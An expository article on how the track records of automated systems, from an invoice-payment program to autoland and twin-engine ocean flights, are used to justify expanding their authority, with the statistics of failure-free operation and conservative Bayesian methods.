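# How track records of automated systems have been used to expand their operational authority

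## What a track record is and how it justifies authority

Automated systems are machines and computer programs that carry out tasks people would otherwise do, such as landing an aircraft, stopping a train or placing a trade. Owners rarely give a new system full authority. It usually starts by offering advice or acting under supervision, and they let it do more as months pass without trouble. They usually justify this by its past performance, much as employers do when they promote people. This reasoning is often sound, but it also depends on less obvious premises, one of which can be false even when past performance is flawless.

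A hypothetical company receives invoices, almost all for less than €5,000, from forty regular suppliers. A program compares each invoice with the purchase order and proposes a payment, which a clerk approves or rejects. After some months, the program has made 1,000 proposals, all of them correct.

A *track record* is the count of a system's successes and failures in past use, together with the conditions in which they occurred. This program's track record therefore includes both its 1,000 successes in 1,000 attempts and the fact that the suppliers were familiar, the sums were small and a clerk was watching.

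*Exposure* is the amount of use behind a record, measured here in invoices and elsewhere in hours, miles or landings. The choice of unit can make a system's record look better than it is. *Software Service History Handbook* (Ferrell and Ferrell, 2002), a guide prepared for the US Federal Aviation Administration, mentions software that operates only during landing. Counting every flight hour as time in service would include long stretches when that software did nothing.

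The *baseline* is the performance people compare a record with, usually that of humans doing the same task. If the company's clerks pay one invoice in 100 wrongly, a system's record of paying 1,000 invoices without an error is impressive, but if they pay one in 50,000 wrongly, the same record provides very little evidence about whether the system or the clerks are better.

The *operating domain* is the range of conditions in which a system works, or in which its record arose. A *safeguard* is anything outside the system that stops its errors from doing harm, such as an interlock, a limit or a backup. For instance, the company's bank won't send more than €20,000 a day from the account. A *human check* is a safeguard in which a person, such as the clerk, reviews, approves or can stop the system's actions.

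### Degrees of authority

*Operational authority* is what a system may do without a person's prior approval, where it may do it, and how much it may affect. It is a matter of permission rather than ability. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI programs that help to run large online services, measures authority by the strongest action a system takes without a new human decision. By that measure, a program that diagnoses faults very well but is only allowed to read data has less authority than a crude controller that can carry out a single pre-approved repair.

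The best-known scale of authority comes from a review of remotely controlled undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) ranked the ways a person and a computer can divide a decision into ten levels. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave the levels the form most people now see. The right-hand column applies them to the invoice program.

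| Level | What the computer does | The invoice program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does it all | The clerk reads and pays every bill |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Lists everything the clerk could do with a bill |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Shows "pay" and "query" only |
| 4 | Suggests one | Recommends "pay"; the clerk makes the transfer |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Pays when the clerk clicks |
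| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Pays at five o'clock unless the clerk objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Pays and sends the clerk a list |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Pays; the clerk can look it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | Pays and reports only what it flags |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Pays, with no report and no override |

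The program in the example starts at level 5, where no money leaves the account on a day when the clerk is ill. At level 6, which looks like only a small step up, all of it would leave that day.

The scale measures only one dimension of authority. A program that pays forty known suppliers up to €5,000 and a program that pays anyone any amount can both be at level 7. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) therefore separates the level of a system's autonomy from its scope. A robot vacuum cleaner that plans its cleaning around the owner's day, for example, has a wider scope than one that only crosses a room and avoids the furniture. The paper adds that widening a system's scope can lower its level of autonomy, because the system may meet tasks that it cannot do without help.

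An *expansion* is any increase in operational authority, and it can take four forms:

- fewer approvals: the program pays without the clerk;
- wider scope: it pays suppliers it has never dealt with;
- larger stakes: it pays bills of €400,000;
- fewer safeguards: the company asks the bank to lift the daily limit.

A clerk's approval is a safeguard, so removing it is two kinds of expansion at once. The last item on the list is meant to cover all the safeguards that don't involve approval.

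### The six conditions

With these terms the argument from a track record to new authority can be set out in full. It starts from the observation that the system has done well by comparison with the baseline. It then needs six conditions:

1. *Enough exposure.* The record is long enough to tell a good system from a lucky one.
2. *Same system.* What will act tomorrow is what earned the record.
3. *Same operating domain.* It will meet the conditions in which it earned the record.
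4. *Same safeguards.* Whatever stood ready to catch its errors then will stand ready now.
5. *Failures properly counted.* Errors that happened are in the record.
6. *Tolerable worst loss.* If the record misleads, the owner and everyone else affected can bear the worst result.

If all six hold, the system's authority may grow.

Aviation engineers have used a very similar list since the 1990s. DO-178B, the industry's 1992 standard for aircraft software, allows a maker to offer a program's "product service history" as partial evidence that it is fit to fly. Ferrell and Ferrell explain that the strength of this evidence depends on six items: version control, the quality of problem reporting, the stability of the software, the relevance of the earlier operating environment, the actual error rates, and the effect of modifications. These clearly include four of the conditions above. The handbook's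 commentary covers the other two. It recommends distinguishing the software's own fault tolerance from the protection provided by the surrounding system, and it urges caution when the record comes from a use in which failure mattered less.

People usually think first of exposure, the number of cases a track record covers, and statistics can estimate how much that number shows about reliability. A system that has made 1,000 correct payments could plausibly still have a true error rate of one or two in a thousand.

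An update can make it unclear whether a track record still belongs to the same system. If, after invoice 700, the vendor replaced the part of the invoice program that reads text, the present program's record could be counted as 1,000 invoices or as 300. According to Ferrell and Ferrell, DO-178B gives no rule for restarting the count. They also point out that some customers install a patch and others do not, so a product's history splits into separate histories for different versions.

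*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) takes the strictest view of the operating domain. It argues that a statistical claim holds only if future inputs follow exactly the same distribution as past ones. Its hypothetical example is software with a maintenance mode that one unusual combination of inputs switches on. The operating history doesn't include that combination because nobody regards maintenance as normal use. In the new application the combination occurs now and then, and each time the software stops doing its job. The paper also reports a real test of software whose developer had assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals in any way. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. The GPS signal had always been part of the operating domain, but nobody had listed it. The paper's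 standard seems about right for software that has to shut down a chemical reactor, though a company automating its bill payments can accept a looser one.

Counting failures is also hard. Ladkin and Littlewood require that every failure be detected and that there be no false alarms. Ordinary users fall well short of that standard. They find a way around a fault and stop reporting it, as Ferrell and Ferrell note, and a vendor may not ask to hear about the same fault twice. A track record also depends on which cases the system attempted. If the invoice program handed 250 awkward bills back to the clerk, its record is 1,000 right out of 1,250 received. Zhao and colleagues ask evaluators to publish both numbers because a system can raise its apparent accuracy by taking only the easy cases.

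The argument often fails because it needs all six conditions together. *Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience in Airborne Systems* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016) provides decision diagrams for applicants who want credit for a record, with questions about whether the record is relevant and sufficient. Most paths through the diagrams end with the applicant discarding the record. Mutuel, Bayle and Aime thought this restrictive enough to propose a second method, which treats the system as a closed box and ties the credit to a minimum period of service.

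### What each expansion does to the argument

Using a track record to justify expanding a program's authority raises a problem that careful record-keeping can't remove. Several of the conditions for relying on the record require that nothing important has changed, but the owner wants to change what the program is allowed to do. A record that met every condition exactly would support leaving the program's authority as it is. Every expansion therefore strains at least one condition, and it helps to know which one and how badly.

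Suppose the company now lets the program pay bills without the clerk's approval. The "same safeguards" condition no longer holds, because the program and the clerk produced the record together. How much this matters depends on what the company counted. If the log contains the program's proposals before the clerk saw them, the clerk had nothing to correct in 1,000 cases, and the company loses little by dropping the check on bills of that kind. If the log contains only the final payments, the clerk may have corrected thirty of them without the log showing it. Removing the clerk also makes later counts less reliable, because the clerk was the one who noticed errors, and a supplier who is paid twice may not report it. Unnoticed errors are then counted as successes, so the record becomes weaker evidence even as it grows longer. Parasuraman and colleagues make the general point that automation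 changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, as when a clerk who used to examine every bill only glances at a list.

New suppliers change the program's operating domain. The company had bank details on file for its forty regular suppliers, but a new supplier's details arrive on the invoice, so the program must now judge whether the account belongs to the business named there. It never had to do this in the previous 1,000 invoices, so its exposure for this task is zero. Ferrell and Ferrell give a similar example of a product with 10,000 copies in use, where only the ten working in conditions like the proposed ones count as relevant experience.

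The same program, with the same error rate, can do more harm when it handles larger sums. An error on a €2,000 bill is a nuisance, but one on a €400,000 bill could leave the company unable to pay its staff, so the condition that the worst loss be tolerable may no longer hold. The operating domain may also change, since large contracts often come with stage payments and deductions that small bills lack. One response is a *fixed ceiling*, a limit on authority that no amount of good performance can raise. For example, a director might have to sign for any bill above €50,000, whatever the program's record. Ferrell and Ferrell come close to this when they conclude that a service history may be the wrong kind of evidence for the more critical systems.

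The bank's daily limit was meant to cap the loss on a bad day. It is the most tempting thing to remove because none of the 1,000 payments triggered it, but a record without a bad day gives no evidence of how large that loss would be.

Expansion can still be reasonable when a condition is strained, because the owner knows what evidence is missing and can often get it easily. The clerk can keep approving payments to new suppliers until the program has a record with them. The program can decide on large bills without sending the money, while somebody compares its decisions with the director's. For online services, Zhao and colleagues recommend starting with a "shadow" period, in which the system watches live events but changes nothing, and then allowing a few narrow actions that people can reverse. They would also take authority back when the evidence, the system's connections or its working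 conditions change materially. But they observe that evidence gets thinner as authority rises, because a system that acts exposes the live service to the errors under study.

### Three roles for a record

Whether a record was good enough is a separate question from whether it affected the decision. The same 1,000 invoices can appear in three quite different accounts of how the decision was made.

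A track record can be the reason a system is given more authority. For example, a finance director might announce in January that a program may pay small bills without a clerk's approval once it has proposed 1,000 payments without an error. In June, the director reads the log, sees that the program has met the condition, and lets it pay small bills alone. If the log had contained ten errors, the clerk would still be approving those payments.

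In another case, the record is a formal requirement. The company's auditors forbid unattended payments without six months of logged operation, so the director, who wants the change to save money, collects the six months. Industrial safety has real rules like this. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, lets a plant use a component that nobody has assessed against the standard only if it is "proven in use". The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) lists the minimum the user must then have, including recorded hours in use, revision records for the device's software, evidence that the application is clearly comparable, and a formal system for collecting failure data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones. A record that satisfies a rule can also be a substitute for better evidence that nobody has. The policy describes people being drawn to the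 proven-in-use route when, for instance, designers of a new plant cannot find an assessed device, and Ferrell and Ferrell note that aviation manufacturers often turn to service history because complete development records are unavailable.

In the third story, someone cites the record only after the decision is made. Two clerks resign in December, unpaid bills pile up, and on a Friday evening the director switches on automatic payment. A memo sent on Monday mentions the system's 1,000 correct proposals. The director acted because of cost or crisis, and would probably have done the same with a worse record but justified it differently.

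Each historical case below fits one of these roles, or two if a rule required a record and the people in charge also based their decision on it. The best clues to the role are usually dates and thresholds, which can show whether anyone set the required performance in advance and whether anyone was prepared to refuse. The role doesn't show whether the expansion was justified, since the director who acted in a panic may have had excellent evidence in the log, and the one who kept a promise may have chosen 1,000 as the threshold because it was a round number.

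## How much failure-free operation proves

Statistics can quantify the first of the six conditions, enough exposure. The basic calculation treats each use of a system as a trial that either succeeds or fails. It assumes that the trials are independent, so one result doesn't affect the chances of the next, and that the chance of failure stays constant.

Let p be the chance that the invoice program gets any one bill wrong. It gets a bill right with probability 1 − p, and N in a row right with probability (1 − p)^N. A program with a high error rate would need luck to manage a long clean run. The calculation looks for the error rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

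(1 − p)^N = 0.05

If a system completes N independent operations without a mistake, statisticians say with 95% confidence that its true error rate is below p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is very close to 3/N for large N. If the true rate were any higher than p, more than 95% of runs of that length would contain at least one mistake.

Ten correct invoices give a bound of 25.9%. A program that gets a quarter of all invoices wrong still has about a one-in-eighteen chance of getting ten right. Someone who has approved ten actions by an AI agent and found no errors has no better evidence. A run of 250 without an error, the number in a rule on prescription renewals discussed later, gives about 1.2%. The invoice program's 1,000 correct proposals give 0.3%, or three errors per thousand.

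"95% confidence" in a bound on the error rate means that a system with an error rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. This is easy to confuse with a 95% probability that the error rate is below the bound, but *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) stresses that the two are radically different. The probability that a particular system's error rate is below the bound also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

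An invoice-paying program must pay 299 invoices in a row correctly to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is lower than that of clerks who pay one in 100 wrongly. It must pay about 150,000 in a row correctly if the clerks pay only one in 50,000 wrongly.

Real records usually contain some failures. The calculation then looks for the error rate at which the observed number of failures, or fewer, would have had a 5% chance. For 1,000 invoices it gives these results:

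| Errors seen | Observed error rate | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.63% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.05% |

After one error, the program would have to process nearly 600 more invoices without another mistake to get back to a bound of 0.3%. But as errors accumulate, the bound moves closer to the observed error rate, from almost five times that rate after one error to about twice that rate after five.

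### Rare disasters

The same formula also gives the amount of failure-free operation needed to show that a failure is rare. To support a claim that a failure happens less than once in a million trials, a system needs about three million trials without one.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the US research institute RAND, applied this to self-driving cars. In 2013, US road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Putting that rate into the formula gives N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109), or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. By then, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years, though driverless taxis have since gone much further.

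Even 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. If the cars were 20% safer than people, Kalra and Paddock calculate that it would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with 95% confidence. If they were only 5% safer, it would take 215 billion miles and nearly 10,000 years. The human baseline would also change over that time. The US death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 and had since fallen.

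More common events are much easier to study. The fleet could demonstrate, at the same confidence, that it matches the human rate of reported crashes by driving 1.6 million miles without one, which would take about a month. This is useful to the extent that crashes predict deaths. A car that reliably avoids minor collisions could still perform poorly in the unusual situations in which people die.

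### Why testing could not certify life-critical software

The most demanding requirements come from aviation, where the target for some equipment is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Under the rule of 3/N, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. In 1993 two pairs of researchers independently argued that no practical amount of testing could demonstrate such low failure rates.

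In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is ten billion hours, so a tester running one copy would expect to wait 1.1 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would still be 114 years.

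Testers can repair faults as they find them and extrapolate the improvement, but even this can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli tried it with published data on a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed its first six bugs. If the trend had continued perfectly, the program would have reached the required standard once programmers had removed 23 bugs. But each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the one before, and finding the last of them would have taken about 340,000 years.

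Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, put the problem in terms of prediction. Suppose an observer starts with no reason to favour one failure rate over another, and then watches a system run for t hours without failing. High failure rates now look implausible, but many lower ones remain. Averaging over all of them, weighted by how well each fits the record, gives the chance that the system will survive a further s hours:

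t / (t + s)

When s equals t, the probability is one half, so a thousand hours without failure support only even odds of another thousand. They support a 91% chance of another hundred hours and a 10% chance of another nine thousand. By the same reasoning, the invoice program, with its 1,000 correct bills, has roughly an even chance of getting the next 1,000 all right. A clean record is good evidence about a period much shorter than the record itself, but people who expand a system's authority usually want to use it for longer, or more heavily, than before.

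Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in a newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that they had also examined evidence from repair trends, backup systems and good engineering practice. Combining all of this evidence supported stronger claims, but these claims still fell several orders of magnitude short of some real requirements. Littlewood and Strigini thought the honest responses were either to keep software with such requirements out of use or to deploy it with limited confidence and treat the acceptable risk as a political decision. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter, from no more than one failure in ten million demands for the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station to no more than one in a billion for the system proposed for the UK's later EPR reactors.

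According to Littlewood and Strigini, aviation software is certified under the DO-178B standard mainly on the care taken in developing it, because nobody can prove the required failure rate in practice. They consider this insufficient. But scheduled air travel has been remarkably safe, as Strigini (2025) acknowledged in a workshop talk, so the failure rate may be very low even if nobody can demonstrate that in advance. The lack of advance proof does mean that a new aircraft's software gets its authority before it has a track record that could justify it.

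The 1993 argument also has exceptions. Butler and Finelli calculated that software could in principle meet the one-in-a-billion standard after 1.3 years of testing if it receives a new input only once a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second. They add that flight controls are very different, because they take in ten or more inputs per second. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) found that engineers can put a figure on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini deny having set any universal limit. They point out that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, but that the main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct.

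### Adding what people knew beforehand

The calculations so far have ignored what engineers knew about a system before it went into use. Bayesian inference is the standard way to include that knowledge. It starts with a probability for every possible failure rate (the "prior") and adjusts these probabilities to fit the record. But nobody can honestly supply a complete prior for a new kind of car, so people make up details to fill the gaps. When the record contains few failures or none, the result depends heavily on those details.

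*Conservative Bayesian inference*, developed by researchers at City, University of London and their collaborators, asks for much less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied it to the problem of the 275 million miles. It works as follows:

1. The assessor states one partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. This might come from simulations and from checks on a simple emergency braking system.
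2. The assessor says nothing about how the other 10% is distributed, apart from setting a floor below which no real car's failure rate could go.
3. The method considers every prior that agrees with these statements and uses the one that leads to the least reassuring conclusion.

For a record without deaths, that worst case is a 90% chance that the car is exactly 100 times safer than a human driver and a 10% chance that it is very slightly more dangerous.

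The assessor starts at odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the safe car and wants 95% confidence, or 19 to 1, so the driving has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. Each mile without a death is slightly more likely with the safe car than with the dangerous one, and 69 million such miles are enough. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence, or odds of 1 to 9, has to multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million miles. A strong prior reduces the driving required in the RAND estimate by three-quarters, while a weak one increases it by nearly as much.

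Conservative assumptions cannot correct a bad prior, however. Being 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers is a bold assumption before it has driven on public roads.

How much confidence failure-free operation justifies depends mostly on the prior, and priors can be badly wrong even for software that engineers developed and checked at great expense. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, cite the early Space Shuttle software, which had a one-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket.

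The method can also estimate how much a record still counts after the system changes. Suppose the company installs new software after the car has driven its 69 million miles without a death. If assessors are 99% sure that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, it needs about 19 million more miles to reach the same confidence. If they are only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the original version needed from scratch. This is because the assessors started with a strong belief in the original design, but believe only that the new version is probably no worse. The same figures apply if the company keeps the software but moves the car to another city.

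### Letting limited use justify wider use

Bishop and colleagues focus on the probability that a system will get through a stated amount of future use without a mishap, because a regulator deciding whether it may run for another year doesn't need to know its failure rate to nine decimal places. They use the name *confidence bootstrapping* for the common practice of starting small, using the clean record to justify a larger operation, and repeating the process.

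In its simplest form, the method needs a prior probability that the system contains no dangerous design fault. It also assumes that mishaps are independent and that neither the system nor its use changes. Suppose the prior probability is 90% and the system has run for a year without a mishap. The worst case is a fault that causes mishaps rarely enough to have stayed hidden for that year but often enough to appear in the next five. The formula gives this fault a 69% chance of staying hidden for one year and a 16% chance of staying hidden for five more. After the clean year, the probability that the system has no fault rises from 90% to about 93%. Adding the small chance that it has a fault that stays hidden for the next five years gives 94% confidence in five more years without a mishap.

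With no prior knowledge, the formula t / (t + s) would give only 17%. Most of the difference comes from the prior. A system with a 90% chance of being faultless already had at least a 90% chance of running for any period without failure, and the year without failures added four percentage points.

These five years assume that the amount of use stays constant. If a factory keeps adding vehicles at a steady rate, the same confidence covers only about another year and a half, because each future year contains more driving than the last. An owner can use the calculation to limit how fast a fleet grows. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, the assessors have 80% prior confidence that a car's accident rate is acceptably low, and they want at least a 90% chance of no accidents during testing. Each vehicle-month of accident-free driving then supports three more. One car could drive for a month,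 three for the next month and nine for the month after that. The fleet would then have 13 vehicle-months behind it, which would support nine cars for another 4.3 months.

This seems a sound way to run a pilot, but it suits some systems much better than others. An automated truck in a mine does a simple job in a closed area, and its owner can avoid changing it. A car for the general public gets frequent software updates, and hardly anyone would believe it has a substantial chance of being free of faults. It will also have accidents eventually, even if it is very safe, and in the simple version of the method a single accident removes all confidence. Bishop and colleagues think that is reasonable in the first weeks of testing but accept that they need a different method later.

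### When 1,000 trials count as fewer

All these results depend on the number of independent trials in a record, which can be far smaller than the number of cases. Suppose the invoice program's 1,000 bills included 25 from each of its 40 suppliers. A supplier uses the same layout every month, so a program that reads the first bill correctly will probably read the other 24 correctly too. If layout alone determines whether the program reads a bill correctly, the company has run only 40 independent trials, and the program could still misread up to 7.2% of layouts.

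Later bills from the same supplier usually add some evidence. A standard approximation from survey statistics divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases in each group and r is the correlation between results within a group. With 25 bills per supplier and a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,000 invoices count as about 294 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 1%.

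The right number depends on what the company wants the program to do next. The figure of 40 is too low if the program will handle only the same 40 suppliers, because it has already shown that it can read their bills. If the company wants it to pay new suppliers, 40 is much more accurate than 1,000, but even 40 assumes that the new suppliers resemble the old ones.

Miles and hours can overstate exposure in the same way. A thousand cars driving around one city in July cover a great distance without meeting snow, and since they all run the same software, the first snowfall may cause trouble for all of them at once. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict winter safety, and note that a single test car cannot sample every region where a future fleet will operate. They still consider independence a tolerable approximation when mishaps are rare. Zhao, Salako and colleagues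 left correlated failures for future work, so their figures of 69 and 476 million miles don't account for such failures.

Shared causes also weaken the protection backups provide. Butler and Finelli describe a design in which three teams write separate versions of a program and the system uses the majority result. If each version fails independently once in a million runs, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult. When the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million test cases, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

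Even a very long test can miss a tendency for software versions to fail together. In a hypothetical case from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed that the versions fail independently would estimate the system's failure rate at about three in ten billion per hour, more than 300 times too low.

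A forged invoice good enough to fool the invoice company's program may well fool its clerk too. If the program misses one bad invoice in 1,000 and the clerk misses one in 100, the company would therefore be wrong to multiply those rates and conclude that only one in 100,000 will get past both.

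## Authority granted in steps: aircraft and trains

Regulators can decide in advance what a system must achieve before they give it more authority. If each increase is small, the system's record at one level provides evidence for granting the next. Automatic landing and long flights by twin-engine airliners both expanded this way. Authority can also be withdrawn and restored, as when Washington's metro stopped running its trains automatically after a fatal collision in 2009 and resumed in December 2024.

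### Landing without seeing the runway

Britain's Blind Landing Experimental Unit, a government research team formed at the end of the Second World War, wanted aircraft to land themselves in fog. According to McManus of the aircraft maker Hawker Siddeley, its method has the autopilot follow a radio beam down to between 100 and 150 feet, then hold the aircraft's attitude steady until about 50 feet. The autopilot then begins to raise the nose and close the throttles, using a radio altimeter to keep the rate of descent proportional to height. The aircraft sinks at 10 feet per second at 50 feet and at 2 feet per second at 10 feet.

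The unit first demonstrated the whole system in 1950. By October 1958 it had made over 2,000 fully automatic landings, according to *The development of Automatic Landing* (Easson, 2011), an account by a former member of the unit who flew on many of the trials. In December 1962 the Minister of Aviation told Parliament that the total had passed 10,000 "safe landings" (Hansard, 1962), but did not say how many had been attempted. There had been mishaps, such as a research aircraft landing so hard that its undercarriage collapsed (Ferrier, 2024, *Blind Faith*).

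British regulators and engineers aimed for no more than one fatal accident in ten million automatic landings. Showing this from landing records alone would take 30 million landings without a fatal accident. Even 10,000 landings without a mishap would have ruled out only fatal accident rates above about one in 3,300, far short of what airlines needed.

Engineers tried to make up the difference through design. The research aircraft had used a single channel of equipment, so one fault could cause a crash. The Trident, an airliner built for British European Airways, had three channels that shared no parts, and if one disagreed with the other two, the system disconnected it. If each channel failed independently once in 10,000 landings, a rate that engineers can measure, two would fail in the same landing only about three times in 100 million. By this calculation the design could meet the target,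 but only if the engineers had found every cause that could affect two channels at once.

The airlines also began with a strong human check. In clear weather the pilot can see the runway and take over from an autopilot that is drifting off course. International rules divide landings into categories by the height at which the pilot must see the runway or abandon the approach, and a lower height leaves the pilot less time to step in. Ferrier explains that approving the system all the way to touchdown at once would have taken longer than the airlines were willing to wait. The table combines Ferrier's figures for the categories with Easson's dates for the Trident's approvals.

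| Category | Pilot must see the runway by | Visibility along the runway | Trident approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | 100–200 feet | more than 350 m | 1968 |
| IIIA | below 100 feet | 200 m | 1972 |
| IIIB | below 50 feet | 50 m | 1975 |

An autopilot's record of landings in clear weather is unusually good evidence for letting it land in fog. Fog doesn't affect a radio altimeter and usually comes with light winds, so a clear, gusty day can be harder for an autopilot. Fog mainly reduces the pilot's chance of catching an error. An airline can account for this by counting every landing in which the pilot took over as a failure, even if the autopilot would have landed safely.

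By 1980 Tridents had made more than 50,000 automatic landings in service. That was still only about 1/600 of the number needed to demonstrate the target, so the approvals must have depended heavily on the three-channel design. Service experience tested the assumptions behind that design and revealed faults that the designers had missed. One early problem was that channels disconnected unnecessarily, which the manufacturers fixed by changing the switches.

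A tally of safe landings would also have counted hard landings as successes, even though they may have damaged the aircraft. Early Tridents sometimes landed hard, and in the 1970s inspectors found fatigue cracks in some of their wing spars. Ferrier links the cracks to the hard landings and reports that the airline scrapped the affected aircraft rather than pay for repairs.

It is unclear how firmly the regulator had fixed its thresholds beforehand. Mayes, who worked for the company that made the Trident's system, wrote in *Autolanding and Safety* that the requirements for landing in very low visibility still existed only as technical notes and working drafts. He attributed this to the regulator's reluctance to invent arbitrary rules for such a new operation. But the trials did win over the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had preferred to give pilots better displays and leave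 them in control. In 1961 it sent an airliner to Britain to try the automatic system, and after further tests at home it became a strong supporter, according to Easson.

### Crossing oceans on two engines

If a twin-engine airliner loses an engine over the ocean, it has to reach an airport on the remaining engine. The rules for such routes, known as ETOPS, concern engines rather than automation, but they are the clearest written example of authority granted in return for reliability. Regulators measure that authority by how many minutes from a suitable airport the route may go, at the aircraft's speed on one engine.

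The American limit was 60 minutes from 1953. Piston engines at the time failed about once every 4,000 hours, according to *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim*, a legal history of the rules (DeSantis, 2013). Jet engines were much more reliable, and regulators exempted three-engine jets in 1964. When Boeing asked for more freedom for twins in 1980, FAA head Lynn Helms replied that it would be "a cold day in hell" before he allowed it. His main objection was that a single engine might not be able to power the electrical, hydraulic and de-icing systems while keeping the aircraft in the air. Boeing added a fourth electrical generator and improved fire protection in the cargo hold, and Helms reportedly changed his mind. The new authority therefore went to aircraft with more safeguards than the ones that had built up the track record.

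| From | Limit for twins | Engine shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 60 minutes | no figure |
| 1985 | 120 minutes | 0.05 |
| 1988 | 180 minutes | 0.02 |
| 2007 | beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 |

Sources disagree about the figure for 1985. DeSantis presents 0.05 as part of the original scheme. But the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003), a proposal for new rules, states that the agency approved aircraft between 1985 and 1989 without a defined standard for engine reliability. Instead, it looked for the cause of every engine problem and required a fix for each. The FAA's account is probably right, because DeSantis cites the revised guidance of 1988 for the number. If so, the first expansion relied on engineers' judgement of the failures, and the numerical standard came later.

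On a ten-hour flight with two engines that each shut down 0.02 times per 1,000 hours, the chance that one of them stops is 2 × 10 × 0.00002, or one in 2,500. If the aircraft then needs three hours to reach an airport, the chance that the other engine stops on the way is 3 × 0.00002, or about one in 17,000. Multiplying the two gives one double failure in about 42 million flights. By the same calculation, a three-hour diversion with these engines is about 50 times safer than a one-hour diversion with the piston engines of 1952.

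Because the failure rate enters twice, halving it cuts the risk to a quarter. The FAA built this into an index of the risk on a route:

index = L × D × E²

L is the length of the route in nautical miles, D is the average distance to a diversion airport and E is the shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours. A route of 5,500 miles with an average diversion of 800 miles and a rate of 0.02 scores 1,760. At a rate of 0.01, a route twice as long with diversions twice as far has the same score. The working group that helped write the proposal concluded that, at this rate, the risk of two unrelated failures no longer justified a limit on diversion time. In 2011 the FAA cleared some Boeing 777s to fly up to 330 minutes from a diversion airport (Boeing, 2011).

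ETOPS avoids much of the statistical difficulty described in the last section because it counts single engine shutdowns, which are common enough to measure. FAA's *Appendix K* normally requires 250,000 engine-hours of service for each combination of aircraft and engine. An engine at the 0.02 limit would shut down about five times in that period. The measurement is still rough, because five shutdowns in 250,000 hours are compatible with a true rate as high as 0.042 at 95% confidence. At that rate, double failures would be more than four times as likely as calculated.

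Like the calculation for the Trident's three channels, this one applies only to independent failures. The FAA considered common causes the bigger threat. An Eastern Airlines jet nearly lost all three engines after mechanics fitted a part incorrectly on each, and volcanic ash over Alaska damaged all four engines of a Boeing 747. An aircraft that runs out of fuel loses every engine, however reliable they are. The remedies are therefore mostly procedures, such as forbidding one mechanic to work on both engines before the same flight.

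Maintenance is also why each airline needs its own approval. In the first months of ETOPS, three crews had to shut down engines that ran short of oil because of maintenance errors. In one case, mechanics had not tightened a part on a gearbox. An aircraft with an excellent worldwide record can be much less reliable when a careless airline operates it. Under the 1988 guidance, an airline had to fly for a year with a 120-minute limit before it could apply for 180 minutes. American Airlines received the first 180-minute approval in April 1989, and at the end of that year its older 767s had a shutdown rate of 0.019.

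The FAA can reduce or withdraw an airline's authority, but it doesn't do so automatically when the rate exceeds the limit. An airline with five twins, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would exceed 0.02 after one shutdown. The agency therefore looks at the cause. It may require a change to every aircraft of a type if the design is at fault, or act against one airline if the problem is bad maintenance. It can also act after a single alarming event, even if the rate is still acceptable.

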